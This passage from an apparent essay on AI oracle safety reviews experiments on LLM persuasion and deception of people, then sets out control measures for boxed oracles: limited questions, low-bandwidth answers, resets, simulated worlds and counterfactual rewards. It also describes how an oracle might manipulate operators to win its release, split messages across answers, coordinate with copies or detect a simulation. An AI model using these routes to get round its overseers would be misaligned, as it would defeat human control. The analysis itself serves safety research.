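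The result depends on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, but it was still better at misleading people.

Many decisions, unlike quiz questions, have no answer that people can recognise as right. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 participants to test how well seven models could persuade people on two political questions in the United States: whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. In the first experiment, support for the tuition policy rose by 20.3 percentage points after a conversation with a chatbot and by 13.5 points after a campaign video, compared with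 people who watched something unrelated. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved people by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video in an earlier experiment.

The second experiment compared newer models with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 18.7 points on average, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These averages have large uncertainty, but the models ranked in a similar order on both issues.

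The chatbots had an advantage in the comparison with videos, because a video lasted a minute at most, while a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words and replied to whatever the person said. Part of the difference may come from the conversation itself. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it wrote on the same subject.

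A fairer test lets human persuaders hold a conversation too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran such a test with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of the conversations, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Nobody knew whether their partner was human.

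The human persuaders had a financial incentive to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues that everyone would argue about. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
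| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in these rounds had an estimated effect above the AI's average. (The lead in the last row uses only the AI conversations from that follow-up experiment.)

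About half of the people who initially opposed a proposal still didn't support it after talking to the AI, the best persuader in the experiment. The other 48% did, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

In the last of the four studies, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. Maier and colleagues, by contrast, found no effect on giving. The newer result shows that an AI can change behaviour when instructed to, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than breaking a promise to an employer.

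### Why the models persuade

The simplest explanation for the AI's lead is that it writes more. In the comparison with debaters, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that had to write short messages and wait about as long as a debater before sending them. This version had no lead over the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and participants felt they had learned less and heard weaker arguments.

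When restricted to human speed, the AI was as persuasive as a very well-prepared human but no more so, which gives some reason to doubt that models persuade through uncanny insight into people. But the restriction changed both the length of the messages and the delay before them, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show how persuasive a more intelligent system would be with 50 well-chosen words.

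Earlier experiments by Hackenburg and Tappin's team tested a wider range of possible causes. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Each model received one of eight instructions. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Some methods that psychologists have recommended for human persuaders, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. On average, each additional factual claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion.

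Chen and colleagues partly disagree, because the same instruction about facts and evidence made no overall difference in their experiments. It slightly increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 points to 11.0. Using explicit sources and numbers was not clearly related to how far people moved, while suggesting concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, was associated with the largest shifts. Neither team randomly varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed, so the apparent effect of information could partly come from something else that informative conversations share.

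Training made a larger difference in some cases. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 persuasive conversations and trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The oracle in the hospital example made the same calculation, except that here the researchers supplied the preference. The method raised the effect of a small open model with eight billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. It helped models from the leading companies much less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

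Model size alone made only a modest difference. Across all the models, ten times as much computing power in training went with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o that were presumably the same size differed by more than twice that, because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. If the size trend continued linearly, raising the average shift from 10 points to 50 would take about 10²⁵ times as much computing power, which nobody will ever have. This is good evidence that larger versions of today's models won't become irresistible through size alone. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would presumably differ from these models in more than size and could improve its methods of persuasion as the researchers did.

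Personal information also had little effect. Armstrong had warned that an oracle could find each person's weaknesses, but giving the models details about the listener, such as age, political party and a short explanation of the person's view, added only 0.4 points on average. An oracle that had answered the same operator's questions for three years would have far more information about her, including which of its earlier arguments had worked. The small model that learned to single out gullible users from their feedback also suggests that the right personal information can matter a great deal, although its users were simulated.

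### Whether false claims give a persuader away

People would have some natural protection if they found true arguments more convincing than false ones. They did in the quiz, where both the human persuaders and Claude found it harder to lead people to wrong answers than to right ones. But the quiz takers already knew many of the answers.

Costello and colleagues, who showed how much less persuasive a model becomes under a rule against false statements, also compared arguments for and against the same conspiracy theories. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference between the two effects was too small to be meaningful, even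 though most of the theories were false.

Truthful arguments did produce large shifts more often. In that experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Misleading arguments more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it than that it was certainly true.

Participants who heard the misleading version rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than participants who heard the truth rated theirs, and their trust in AI rose more. Part of the reason may be that the model's arguments supported a theory they already found half-plausible. Operators' confidence in an oracle could therefore grow because it misled them.

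Hackenburg and his colleagues also found that people are bad at noticing falsehoods in a conversation. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. In the 2025 experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

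The false claims probably contributed little to persuasion. Telling one large model to invent information made more of its claims false but didn't make them more convincing. A model that tries to produce as many relevant facts as possible may run out of good ones and start making mistakes. An oracle that had far more true information to draw on would not have that problem, so its operators shouldn't expect factual errors to reveal its manipulation.

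Developers can prevent some of this. Costello and colleagues repeated the experiment with four newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. This result is encouraging about misuse by a model's customers, but it is weaker evidence about an oracle that itself wants to mislead people, because the dishonest intention here came from the researchers and GPT-5.2 refused to act on it.

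### Fading effects and growing resistance

Much of the opinion change in these experiments didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, around 40% of the effect remained. The team that compared AI with debaters followed up after five to ten months. Among the people who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A few months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

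Because the effects of persuasion fade, a voter who talks to a chatbot in spring and votes in autumn has some protection. An oracle's operator has less, since they may need only a minute to type a password after being persuaded, and they will read more answers the next morning. It is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, and Hackenburg and his colleagues recommend studying this.

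They also doubt that many people would spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a machine unless they were paid. This seriously limits mass persuasion, but again it does little to protect operators, because their job is to read what the oracle writes.

Some people learn to resist. In the quiz, Claude's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6% before. Liu and colleagues saw no such drop when the persuader was human.

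People who catch an AI misleading them become more cautious, even without training. But the AI in this experiment argued for the wrong answer about half the time, on questions where many people could tell it was wrong. An oracle that misled its operators only about things they couldn't check would give them nothing to learn from.

Direct corrections fully reversed the effect of an AI's persuasion in one experiment, at least in the short term. Costello and colleagues told participants that GPT-4o had misled them in conversations promoting a conspiracy theory, and the model then rebutted its false claims one by one in a second conversation. Among participants who had talked to the version without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. These corrections required knowing which claims were false, so an oracle's operators could correct a colleague's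 mistaken belief this way only if they had a reliable source other than the oracle.

Familiarity with AI may also help people resist persuasion. Across the four conspiracy experiments, people who used AI often were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI were easier to persuade, whichever side it argued. These are correlations, so they don't show that using AI more would make someone more resistant. Politics, age and religion made no clear difference, and education helped only a little. A laboratory shouldn't expect to find operators who are immune to persuasion, but when choosing among candidates it would do better to ask how much they trust AI than what degrees they have.

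One anecdote from the box games suggests that preparation helps people resist persuasion. Tuxedage's last gatekeeper had studied the published accounts of earlier games and thought there was a large chance they would have given in otherwise. Knowing a persuader's methods would plausibly help, and operators could learn from transcripts of weaker systems' earlier attempts, but they would have more trouble preparing for methods that only a superintelligence would think of.

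### From a stranger's opinion to an operator's rule

None of the experiments with language models tested a gatekeeper's task. The participants had no rule to keep and no colleagues to answer to. Most of them lost nothing by moving a slider from 50 to 63, and they had usually thought about the subject for only a few minutes beforehand. An operator who has promised never to connect the oracle to a network, and who expects it to argue that she should, is in a much stronger position to resist.

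The measured effects are large enough to worry about when an oracle gives advice on close decisions, but they give much less reason to think that one conversation would get it released. Suppose an operator would break the rule against releasing the oracle only if she were 90% sure it was benign, and she is currently 60% sure. A shift of 13 percentage points, about what the best models achieved in a conversation about policy, would bring her to 73%, and she would keep the rule. Now suppose she is advising a minister on whether to buy a new computing centre, and thinks the case for it is 45% likely to be sound. The same shift would bring her to 58%, and if she recommends whatever seems more likely than not to be right, she would change her recommendation.

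There is also some evidence that people are more careful about what they do than about what they say they believe. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Arguments for a theory changed private belief considerably but had little effect on what people would post. Breaking a safety rule is probably more like posting in public than rating a belief on a slider, because other people may find out and object.

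The donation experiment is evidence on the other side, since the AI changed what people did with real money. But most people approve of giving to Save the Children, and participants could do it without going back on anything they had said. A closer test would employ people for several weeks, pay them a substantial bonus for keeping a rule, warn them that an AI would try to talk them out of it, and count how many gave in. It could also require some of them to get a second person's approval before breaking the rule. In 2002, Yudkowsky suggested games with a committee of gatekeepers but said he didn't have time to run them.

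Even after a reassuring result, a laboratory would still need every operator to keep the rule every time, and an average rate of resistance is weak evidence of that. Suppose that ten operators each have 300 conversations a year with an oracle, and that each conversation has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in a broken rule. The chance that nobody breaks the rule all year is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. If the chance per conversation were one in 100,000, the figure would be about 97%. These two cases would be hard to tell apart by experiment. Researchers who watched 3,000 attempts at persuasion and saw every one fail could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about one in a thousand.

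## Limiting the questions, the conversation and the length of answers

A laboratory can't count on every operator to resist persuasion, but it can give its oracle fewer chances to persuade them. In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed rules for this, starting with a ban on long, undirected conversations. In such a conversation the oracle's replies help set the subject, and the oracle can learn from each of the operator's reactions how to shape its next reply.

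The persuasion experiments support this rule, since GPT-4o was more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. Operators who follow the rule would write their question in advance, receive one reply and discuss it among themselves.

The drawback is that nobody can clear up a misunderstanding on the spot. If a city asks for the cheapest way across its river and the oracle recommends a ferry that stops every winter, the council has to write a better question and start again. Armstrong (2019) accepted this drawback for the sake of safety in *Contest*, a post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle.

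### Which questions to ask

The 2012 paper also recommends narrow questions because they leave the oracle fewer acceptable answers to choose from. For example, a user would ask "How thick should this beam be?" instead of "How should we build the bridge?"

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom preferred questions with answers that people can understand, check and reverse. They would rather ask for a better bulldozer than for a redesigned world economy. Engineers can study the bulldozer's design, try it in a quarry and go back to the old model if it fails. Nobody could understand a plan for the whole economy in detail or test it before carrying it out. By the time its faults appeared, companies would have closed and people would have moved, and cancelling the plan would not reverse those changes.

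An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another. A city can reverse a new speed limit in a day, but may need years of accident records to learn whether it worked. Doctors can test a vaccine thoroughly but can't remove it from a patient after giving it.

An answer can also be easy to check even if it was very hard to find. In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson collected questions with such answers, such as where the remains of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 are and where to point a radio telescope to find irrefutable evidence of extraterrestrial life. If the oracle names the wrong patch of ocean, the searchers lose some time and money but won't go on believing the answer.

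The 2012 paper suggests that the operators publish a list of the most important questions in advance and make it hard to change, for example by requiring a nine-tenths vote. People can then object to a question before the oracle has given anyone a reason to want it asked, and the oracle's last answer can't easily determine the next question. Putting the most disputed questions at the end would leave time to decide whether to ask them at all.

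A nine-tenths vote is much stricter than a simple majority. Suppose a committee has 20 members, and each has an independent 70% chance of supporting a new question. The question would get a simple majority about 95% of the time, but would get the 18 votes it needs less than 4% of the time. The committee would reject many harmless questions, and it might be too slow in an epidemic. Publishing the list would also reveal to rivals what the laboratory wants to know. The rule is weakest when a race with a competitor makes all the members want the same answer.

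### Predictions and problems

The paper distinguishes predictions from problems. A prediction describes what would happen in given circumstances, such as how hospital waiting times would change if the ministry hired 500 nurses. With a problem, the user asks for a way to reach a goal, such as the best way to shorten waiting times. Problems are riskier because the oracle chooses the method, and the best method by its standard may have effects that nobody thought to rule out. For example, it might suggest that hospitals shorten waiting times by making it harder to join the queue.

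Operators can often ask the oracle for several predictions instead of asking it to solve a problem. The ministry could draw up five policies and ask whether each would make waiting times rise, fall or stay about the same. The oracle would then have only 243 possible sets of answers (3⁵), and every policy would come from a person. The ministry would have to ask separately about costs and patients' health, because a forecast of waiting times covers neither.

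Asking the oracle only about five given policies gives up much of the benefit of a superintelligence, which might have found a better sixth. Predictions also carry a risk, because announcing one can change what happens.

### True answers that shift power

Some questions are dangerous even if the oracle is honest and has no preference about the world. Suppose the leader of a governing party asks how to win every future election, and the oracle gives a plan that works. The oracle hasn't manipulated the leader, but the country has lost its democracy. Bostrom, in *Re: Passive AI*, an early mailing-list post, made the general point that a wise questioner could use an oracle to make later steps safer, while an unwise one might ask dangerous questions.

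Giving everyone the same answers, though seemingly a fair way to stop one side from gaining power, can also help people who want to harm others. An October 2026 paper by Mattsson and colleagues illustrates this with two requests to the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5. The model refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy. It did list such tactics when the user claimed to be the likely victim and asked what to expect, a request that a bully could also send.

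A cleverer AI might be expected to find advice that helps only the victim. Mattsson and colleagues studied this in a model where a defender and an attacker have exactly opposite interests and both read advice from a more capable AI. They proved that three conditions can't all hold:

1. The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
2. In at least one conflict, the attacker still can't work out his.
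3. The AI doesn't know who is asking, so both sides get the same advice.

An example shows why. Each night a guard protects one of two warehouses and a thief tries to rob one of them. A robbery costs £3 million at the first warehouse and £1 million at the second, but it fails and costs nothing if the warehouse is guarded. The guard's best strategy is to protect the first warehouse on three nights in four, chosen at random, because the average loss is then £750,000 whichever warehouse the thief picks.

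The thief's best plan makes the guard's two choices equally good. If he goes to the first warehouse with probability *q*, this means

3*q* = 1 − *q*, so *q* = 1/4

This example is simple enough to solve without help. With thousands of warehouses, the hard part is finding out which ones are worth guarding or robbing, and the guard's plan reveals that. The thief then only has to solve a set of linear equations, which is much easier.

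The theorem is more about what the attacker can work out than how much damage he does. A guard who follows the advice loses no more than £0.75 million a night on average, even if the thief has also read it. The greater danger is to guards who haven't read the advice or can't act on it, because they now face a better-informed thief. The proof also assumes that the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender. It shows that the attacker needed the advice only if a standard conjecture in computer science is true, since otherwise he could have found his strategy without it.

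Secret facts create a similar difficulty. In another of the paper's games, two players each search one of two places for treasure. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets all of it. Otherwise they split it. If neither knows where the treasure is, each can expect half on average. If an AI tells only the defender where it is, her expected share rises to three-quarters, but if it tells both players, her expected share is still half.

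Operators could therefore screen users and give sensitive answers only to defenders. Mattsson and colleagues also suggest asking questions that a genuine defender could answer more easily than an impostor, and encrypting advice so that only the defender can read it. A patient attacker could still behave well for long enough to gain access. Private advice can also leave the defender worse off when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. In one such game, the defender gets a payoff of 3 without an AI and 2 with one that truthfully advises her alone, because the attacker knows that she is well informed and changes his move.

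AI companies had to make a similar choice in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lay in the mathematics and had always existed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and decided not to publish their methods. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

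Nobody has suggested that the models were trying to influence anyone. The findings were true and gave defenders time to replace the weak systems. Details of the methods would have helped attackers too. A mathematical weakness can be a narrow subject, and experts can check the answer, but it fails the test of reversibility because nobody can make people forget a method they have read.

### Counting the possible answers

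Operators can also limit the form of an answer. The 2012 paper considers an oracle that may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". In information theory, the mathematics of communication, a choice among *n* possible answers carries at most log₂(*n*) bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Each of this oracle's replies can therefore convey at most log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits.

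| Permitted answer | Possible answers | Most bits in one answer | Most bits in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.58 | 158 |
| One item from a list of 32 | 32 | 5 | 500 |
| One item from a list of a million | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1,993 |
| A page of 3,000 letters and spaces | 27³⁰⁰⁰ | about 14,000 | about 1.4 million |

The 158 bits in 100 three-way answers can encode any message of 33 letters and spaces, such as "give the oracle a bigger computer". As with yes-or-no answers, the oracle is more likely to steer the operators' decisions than to spell out a message. The answer "undetermined" also lets it steer them by choosing which questions to leave unanswered.

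Useful information takes up bits too. Suppose biologists want the oracle to design a strand of DNA 100 letters long. Each letter is one of four, so the design takes 200 bits, which is at least 127 three-way answers. Any length limit that leaves room for a useful design also leaves room for a harmful one of the same length.

The biologists could instead design eight strands themselves, check that all of them are safe, and ask the oracle which will work best. The answer then needs only three bits. This helps them less, since the best of their eight may be far worse than the best possible strand, but the oracle can't give them a strand they haven't checked.

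A limit on bits also doesn't limit the consequences of an answer. A president who asks whether a radar signal is a real missile attack receives only one bit, but could start a nuclear war because of it. A long poem contains far more bits and may have no effect. Operators therefore need to consider the consequences of each permitted answer as well as how many are permitted.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

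*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) formalizes restricted output as a design called the low-bandwidth oracle. It assumes the worst case, in which the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible message would get it released, and it values release above every other reward. If such an oracle could write anything, it would write that message.

People give the low-bandwidth oracle a list of possible answers, after removing any that might lead to its release, and it may choose only from that list. If they need a more general format, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Nobody knows how to make that estimate for a superintelligence, so a list that people can read is safer.

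The operators also need a way to score the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which company's shares will do best over the next week. If there are *n* companies and the chosen one finishes in place *r*, the reward is

(*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1)

With five companies, the oracle earns 1 for naming the winner, 3/4 for the runner-up and nothing for the company that comes last.

The flaw in this question is that investors may buy whichever shares the oracle names and so make its answer come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke prefer questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer if the oracle stayed silent is still the best when it speaks. Asking which of four valleys will get the most rain next month meets this condition, since naming a valley doesn't change the weather. The condition may fail if the oracle is asked which of four banks will fail first, because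 customers might rush to withdraw their money from whichever bank it names. The oracle could then earn a full reward for naming any of the four, and its preferences might decide which bank fails.

Other questions have no easily measured outcome. Suppose a foundation wants to know which of a million research projects to fund. It could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, compare them after a year and reward the oracle if its choice did better. The answer would carry about 20 bits and could save years of reading proposals.

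Armstrong's contest produced more ideas of this kind. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) names two joint winners for the low-bandwidth design. Wei Dai, a forum user, proposed using the oracle to predict crime. Another user, William_S, proposed using it to criticise plans. Researchers with a plan for building a safe AI would list possible objections, have the oracle pick one, and pick another at random themselves. They would then spend equal time on both and judge which was more useful to think about.

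Scoring an oracle by human judgement can cause the same problem as training chatbots on human ratings, which has led some of them to flatter their users. An oracle that is rewarded when a project impresses the foundation has an incentive to pick the project that will look best after a year, which might be the one with the most skilful publicity. Restricting the oracle to picking a project still helps, because it can't write the publicity itself.

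A short list can also contain a choice with enormous consequences. In the comments on *Contest*, one reader imagined that a hostile AI was about to appear elsewhere, and that one of the options offered to the oracle would lead people to stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle maximum reward after taking over, the oracle would recommend a different option. The people who checked the list would think every answer was harmless, because they wouldn't know about the other AI.

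Combining answers creates another danger. Suppose operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that two messages that are safe separately can be unsafe together, much as bleach and ammonia give off toxic gas when mixed. The operators have checked the 32 short messages, but they still know little about the 1,024 pairs.

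The two oracles have a reason to cooperate, since both would gain if the combined message led to their release. They don't need to communicate if each can predict what the other will write. The operators can avoid this by confirming that the first half is right, and settling that oracle's reward, before they ask for the second. This requires questions whose parts can be checked separately. The method would work for a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit, but not for one that opens only when every digit is right. A single oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions could also split a message across its answers, so each reward must depend on only one answer.

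### Resets, narrow knowledge and simulated worlds

The 2012 paper credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the suggestion that operators reset the oracle after each answer. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, say the purpose is to prevent long-term social engineering. An oracle with a memory could learn over several months that one operator worries about her career and another distrusts the director, and use this to set the two against each other. After a reset, it can use only what it infers about them from the next question.

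The operators keep their memories, however, so they still believe whatever the oracle has persuaded them of. Identical copies of the oracle can also push the operators in the same direction without remembering each other. If every copy prefers more computing power, each can slant its answer slightly that way, and 100 such answers may together persuade the operators to build a new computing centre. Operators can also undo the reset themselves by pasting a summary of the last ten answers into the next question, which they will want to do on any long project.

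Another safeguard is to limit the oracle to one domain. A system that designs bridges needs to know about steel, wind and soil, but it has little need for psychology, which would help it manipulate its readers. A superintelligence might still infer a lot about people from the height of a handrail or the wording of a question. The limit also rules out some of the most valuable questions, including most of those about medicine and government.

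Sarma and Hay describe computer algebra systems, the programs that solve equations for mathematicians, as primitive oracles for a single domain. They argue that flaws in such a program aren't inherently risky if people use it only in that domain. The flaws may become dangerous if the program is part of a more general AI, which could exploit them to give answers that its users would struggle to verify. Sarma and Hay therefore want to connect these programs to software that checks proofs.

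A narrow subject doesn't guarantee harmless answers either. Earlier in 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, to find a way to significantly weaken a digital signature scheme called HAWK. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use, but similar questions about a working system might produce an answer valuable to thieves.

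Operators could also run the oracle inside a simulated world and give it no information about the real one. The oracle would then aim any manipulation at simulated people, and the operators could watch it safely. This might work for questions about mathematics, or about engineering if the simulation followed real physics closely enough. The oracle might still notice a flaw in the simulation and realise that someone was watching.

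Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom rejected the use of a simulated society for social questions. Suppose a government wants to know how rent control would affect its capital. If the simulated society is very different from the real one, the answer will describe the wrong society. But a simulation similar enough to make the answer useful also shows the oracle how real people behave, which the simulation was meant to hide.

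### How chatbots in 2026 compare

The most popular chatbots do almost the opposite of what these rules recommend. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a new memory system for ChatGPT that carries context forward from earlier conversations and updates memories over time (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). Users can talk for hours about almost anything, and nobody publishes their questions in advance or votes on them. Most participants in the British trial described earlier said they had followed the advice they got from an open-ended conversation.

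ChatGPT also does more than answer questions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for 25 August 2026 describe tasks that start automatically when an email arrives, and a browser that can complete tasks on some websites where the user has signed in. In the email-triggered tasks, actions that require approval wait for the user's decision, so a person can still stop some of the system's actions before they take effect.

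These features exist because people want them. Someone with a nut allergy doesn't want to mention it every time they ask for a recipe, and a person planning a funeral may need a long conversation. Current chatbots are also not superintelligent, so rules designed for a superintelligence would greatly inconvenience their users while protecting them from less danger. But users' habits may be hard to change later. Officials who had spent ten years discussing their ministry's budget with a friendly assistant would probably resent a replacement that could only say "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

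Mattsson and colleagues point out that competition and market pressure discourage developers from deliberately limiting what honest users can get from an AI. Training adds to this pressure by rewarding answers that satisfy the request. Mattsson and colleagues call limits on answers a kind of "safety tax", which developers might accept if economic and political conditions were favourable.

Developers have been more willing to restrict who can use a model. Anthropic and OpenAI initially gave only approved organisations access to some of their most advanced systems. This makes it harder for an attacker to ask for dangerous information, and the model remains just as useful to approved users. It gives little protection against a manipulative oracle, because the approved users still hold long conversations with it and are the people whose decisions it would be most likely to try to influence.

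## Removing the system's reason to manipulate

Limits on questions and answers make manipulation harder, but the oracle keeps any reason it had to try. Motivational control means shaping what a system wants, so that it has no reason to cause harm. In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a version they called "calculated indifference". If an oracle doesn't care whether anyone reads its answers, it has no reason to choose an answer for its effect on readers.

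It is hard to make an oracle indifferent to its effect on readers, because it needs some reward for answering well and the obvious rewards depend on what readers do. This is clearly true of operators' ratings, and often true of a reward for accuracy, because people who read a prediction may change what happens.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

A self-fulfilling prediction helps to bring about what it predicts because people hear it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example with fictional companies whose investors and customers listen to an oracle. Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if the oracle said nothing. If the oracle publishes a prediction *o*, the actual profit F becomes

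F = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*

An oracle rewarded for accuracy will look for a number that will be correct after investors have read it. Setting F equal to *o* gives 0.4*o* = 4.2, so *o* = 10.5. The oracle announces 10.5, investors respond, and the company earns 10.5. The oracle's answer is true, but giving it has raised the profit by 75%.

Only one prediction comes true in this example, so the oracle had no real choice. It has more power when several predictions would each come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that announces the probability *p* of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the actual probability becomes

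*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1) × (*p* − 0.6) × (*p* − 0.9)

Each of the forecasts 10%, 60% and 90% is correct once people have read it. The table shows the AI's expected scores under the quadratic rule, a standard method of grading forecasts. When forecasts don't affect events, a forecaster gets the best average score under this rule by reporting honestly.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
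|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The AI scores highest by announcing that a run is certain, even though this forecast is slightly wrong and probably destroys the bank. The announcement makes a run nearly certain, and the rule gives higher scores for confident forecasts of nearly certain events. The AI therefore has a reason to choose this forecast even if it has no goal of harming the bank.

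Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under every scoring rule of this type, there are situations in which the forecast with the best score is inaccurate, even if exactly one forecast would come true. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, a rule can be designed to make the error as small as the operators like, provided that the forecast has only a limited influence on events, but no rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that standard rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules for yes-or-no questions that avoids the problem. But accuracy alone wouldn't protect the bank, since publishing a forecast of 90% would make it accurate.

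### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. The operators ask for the value of something measurable, F, and the oracle writes down an answer, *o*.
2. A random device decides whether an "erasure event", E, occurs. The probability is small, perhaps 1%.
3. If E doesn't occur, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
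4. If E occurs, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until it can measure F, then rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, *o*)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which here means one whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign.

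To find the oracle's best answer, write *m* for the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The expected reward is then

P(E) × [−(variance of F given E) − (*m* − *o*)²]

The oracle can't change the variance, because an answer that nobody reads has no effect on F. It can only reduce the last term, which is zero when *o* = *m*. The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F given the erasure. The probability of erasure changes the size of the expected reward but not which answer is best.

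Suppose that, without any announcement, a company's profit would be 4 or 8 with equal probability. An answer of 6 is always wrong by 2, so its average score is −4. An answer of 8 is right half the time and wrong by 4 the other half, so its average score is −8.

In the original example, the counterfactual oracle answers 6. If people read this, the profit becomes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The oracle still influences the company, but it didn't choose its answer to have that influence.

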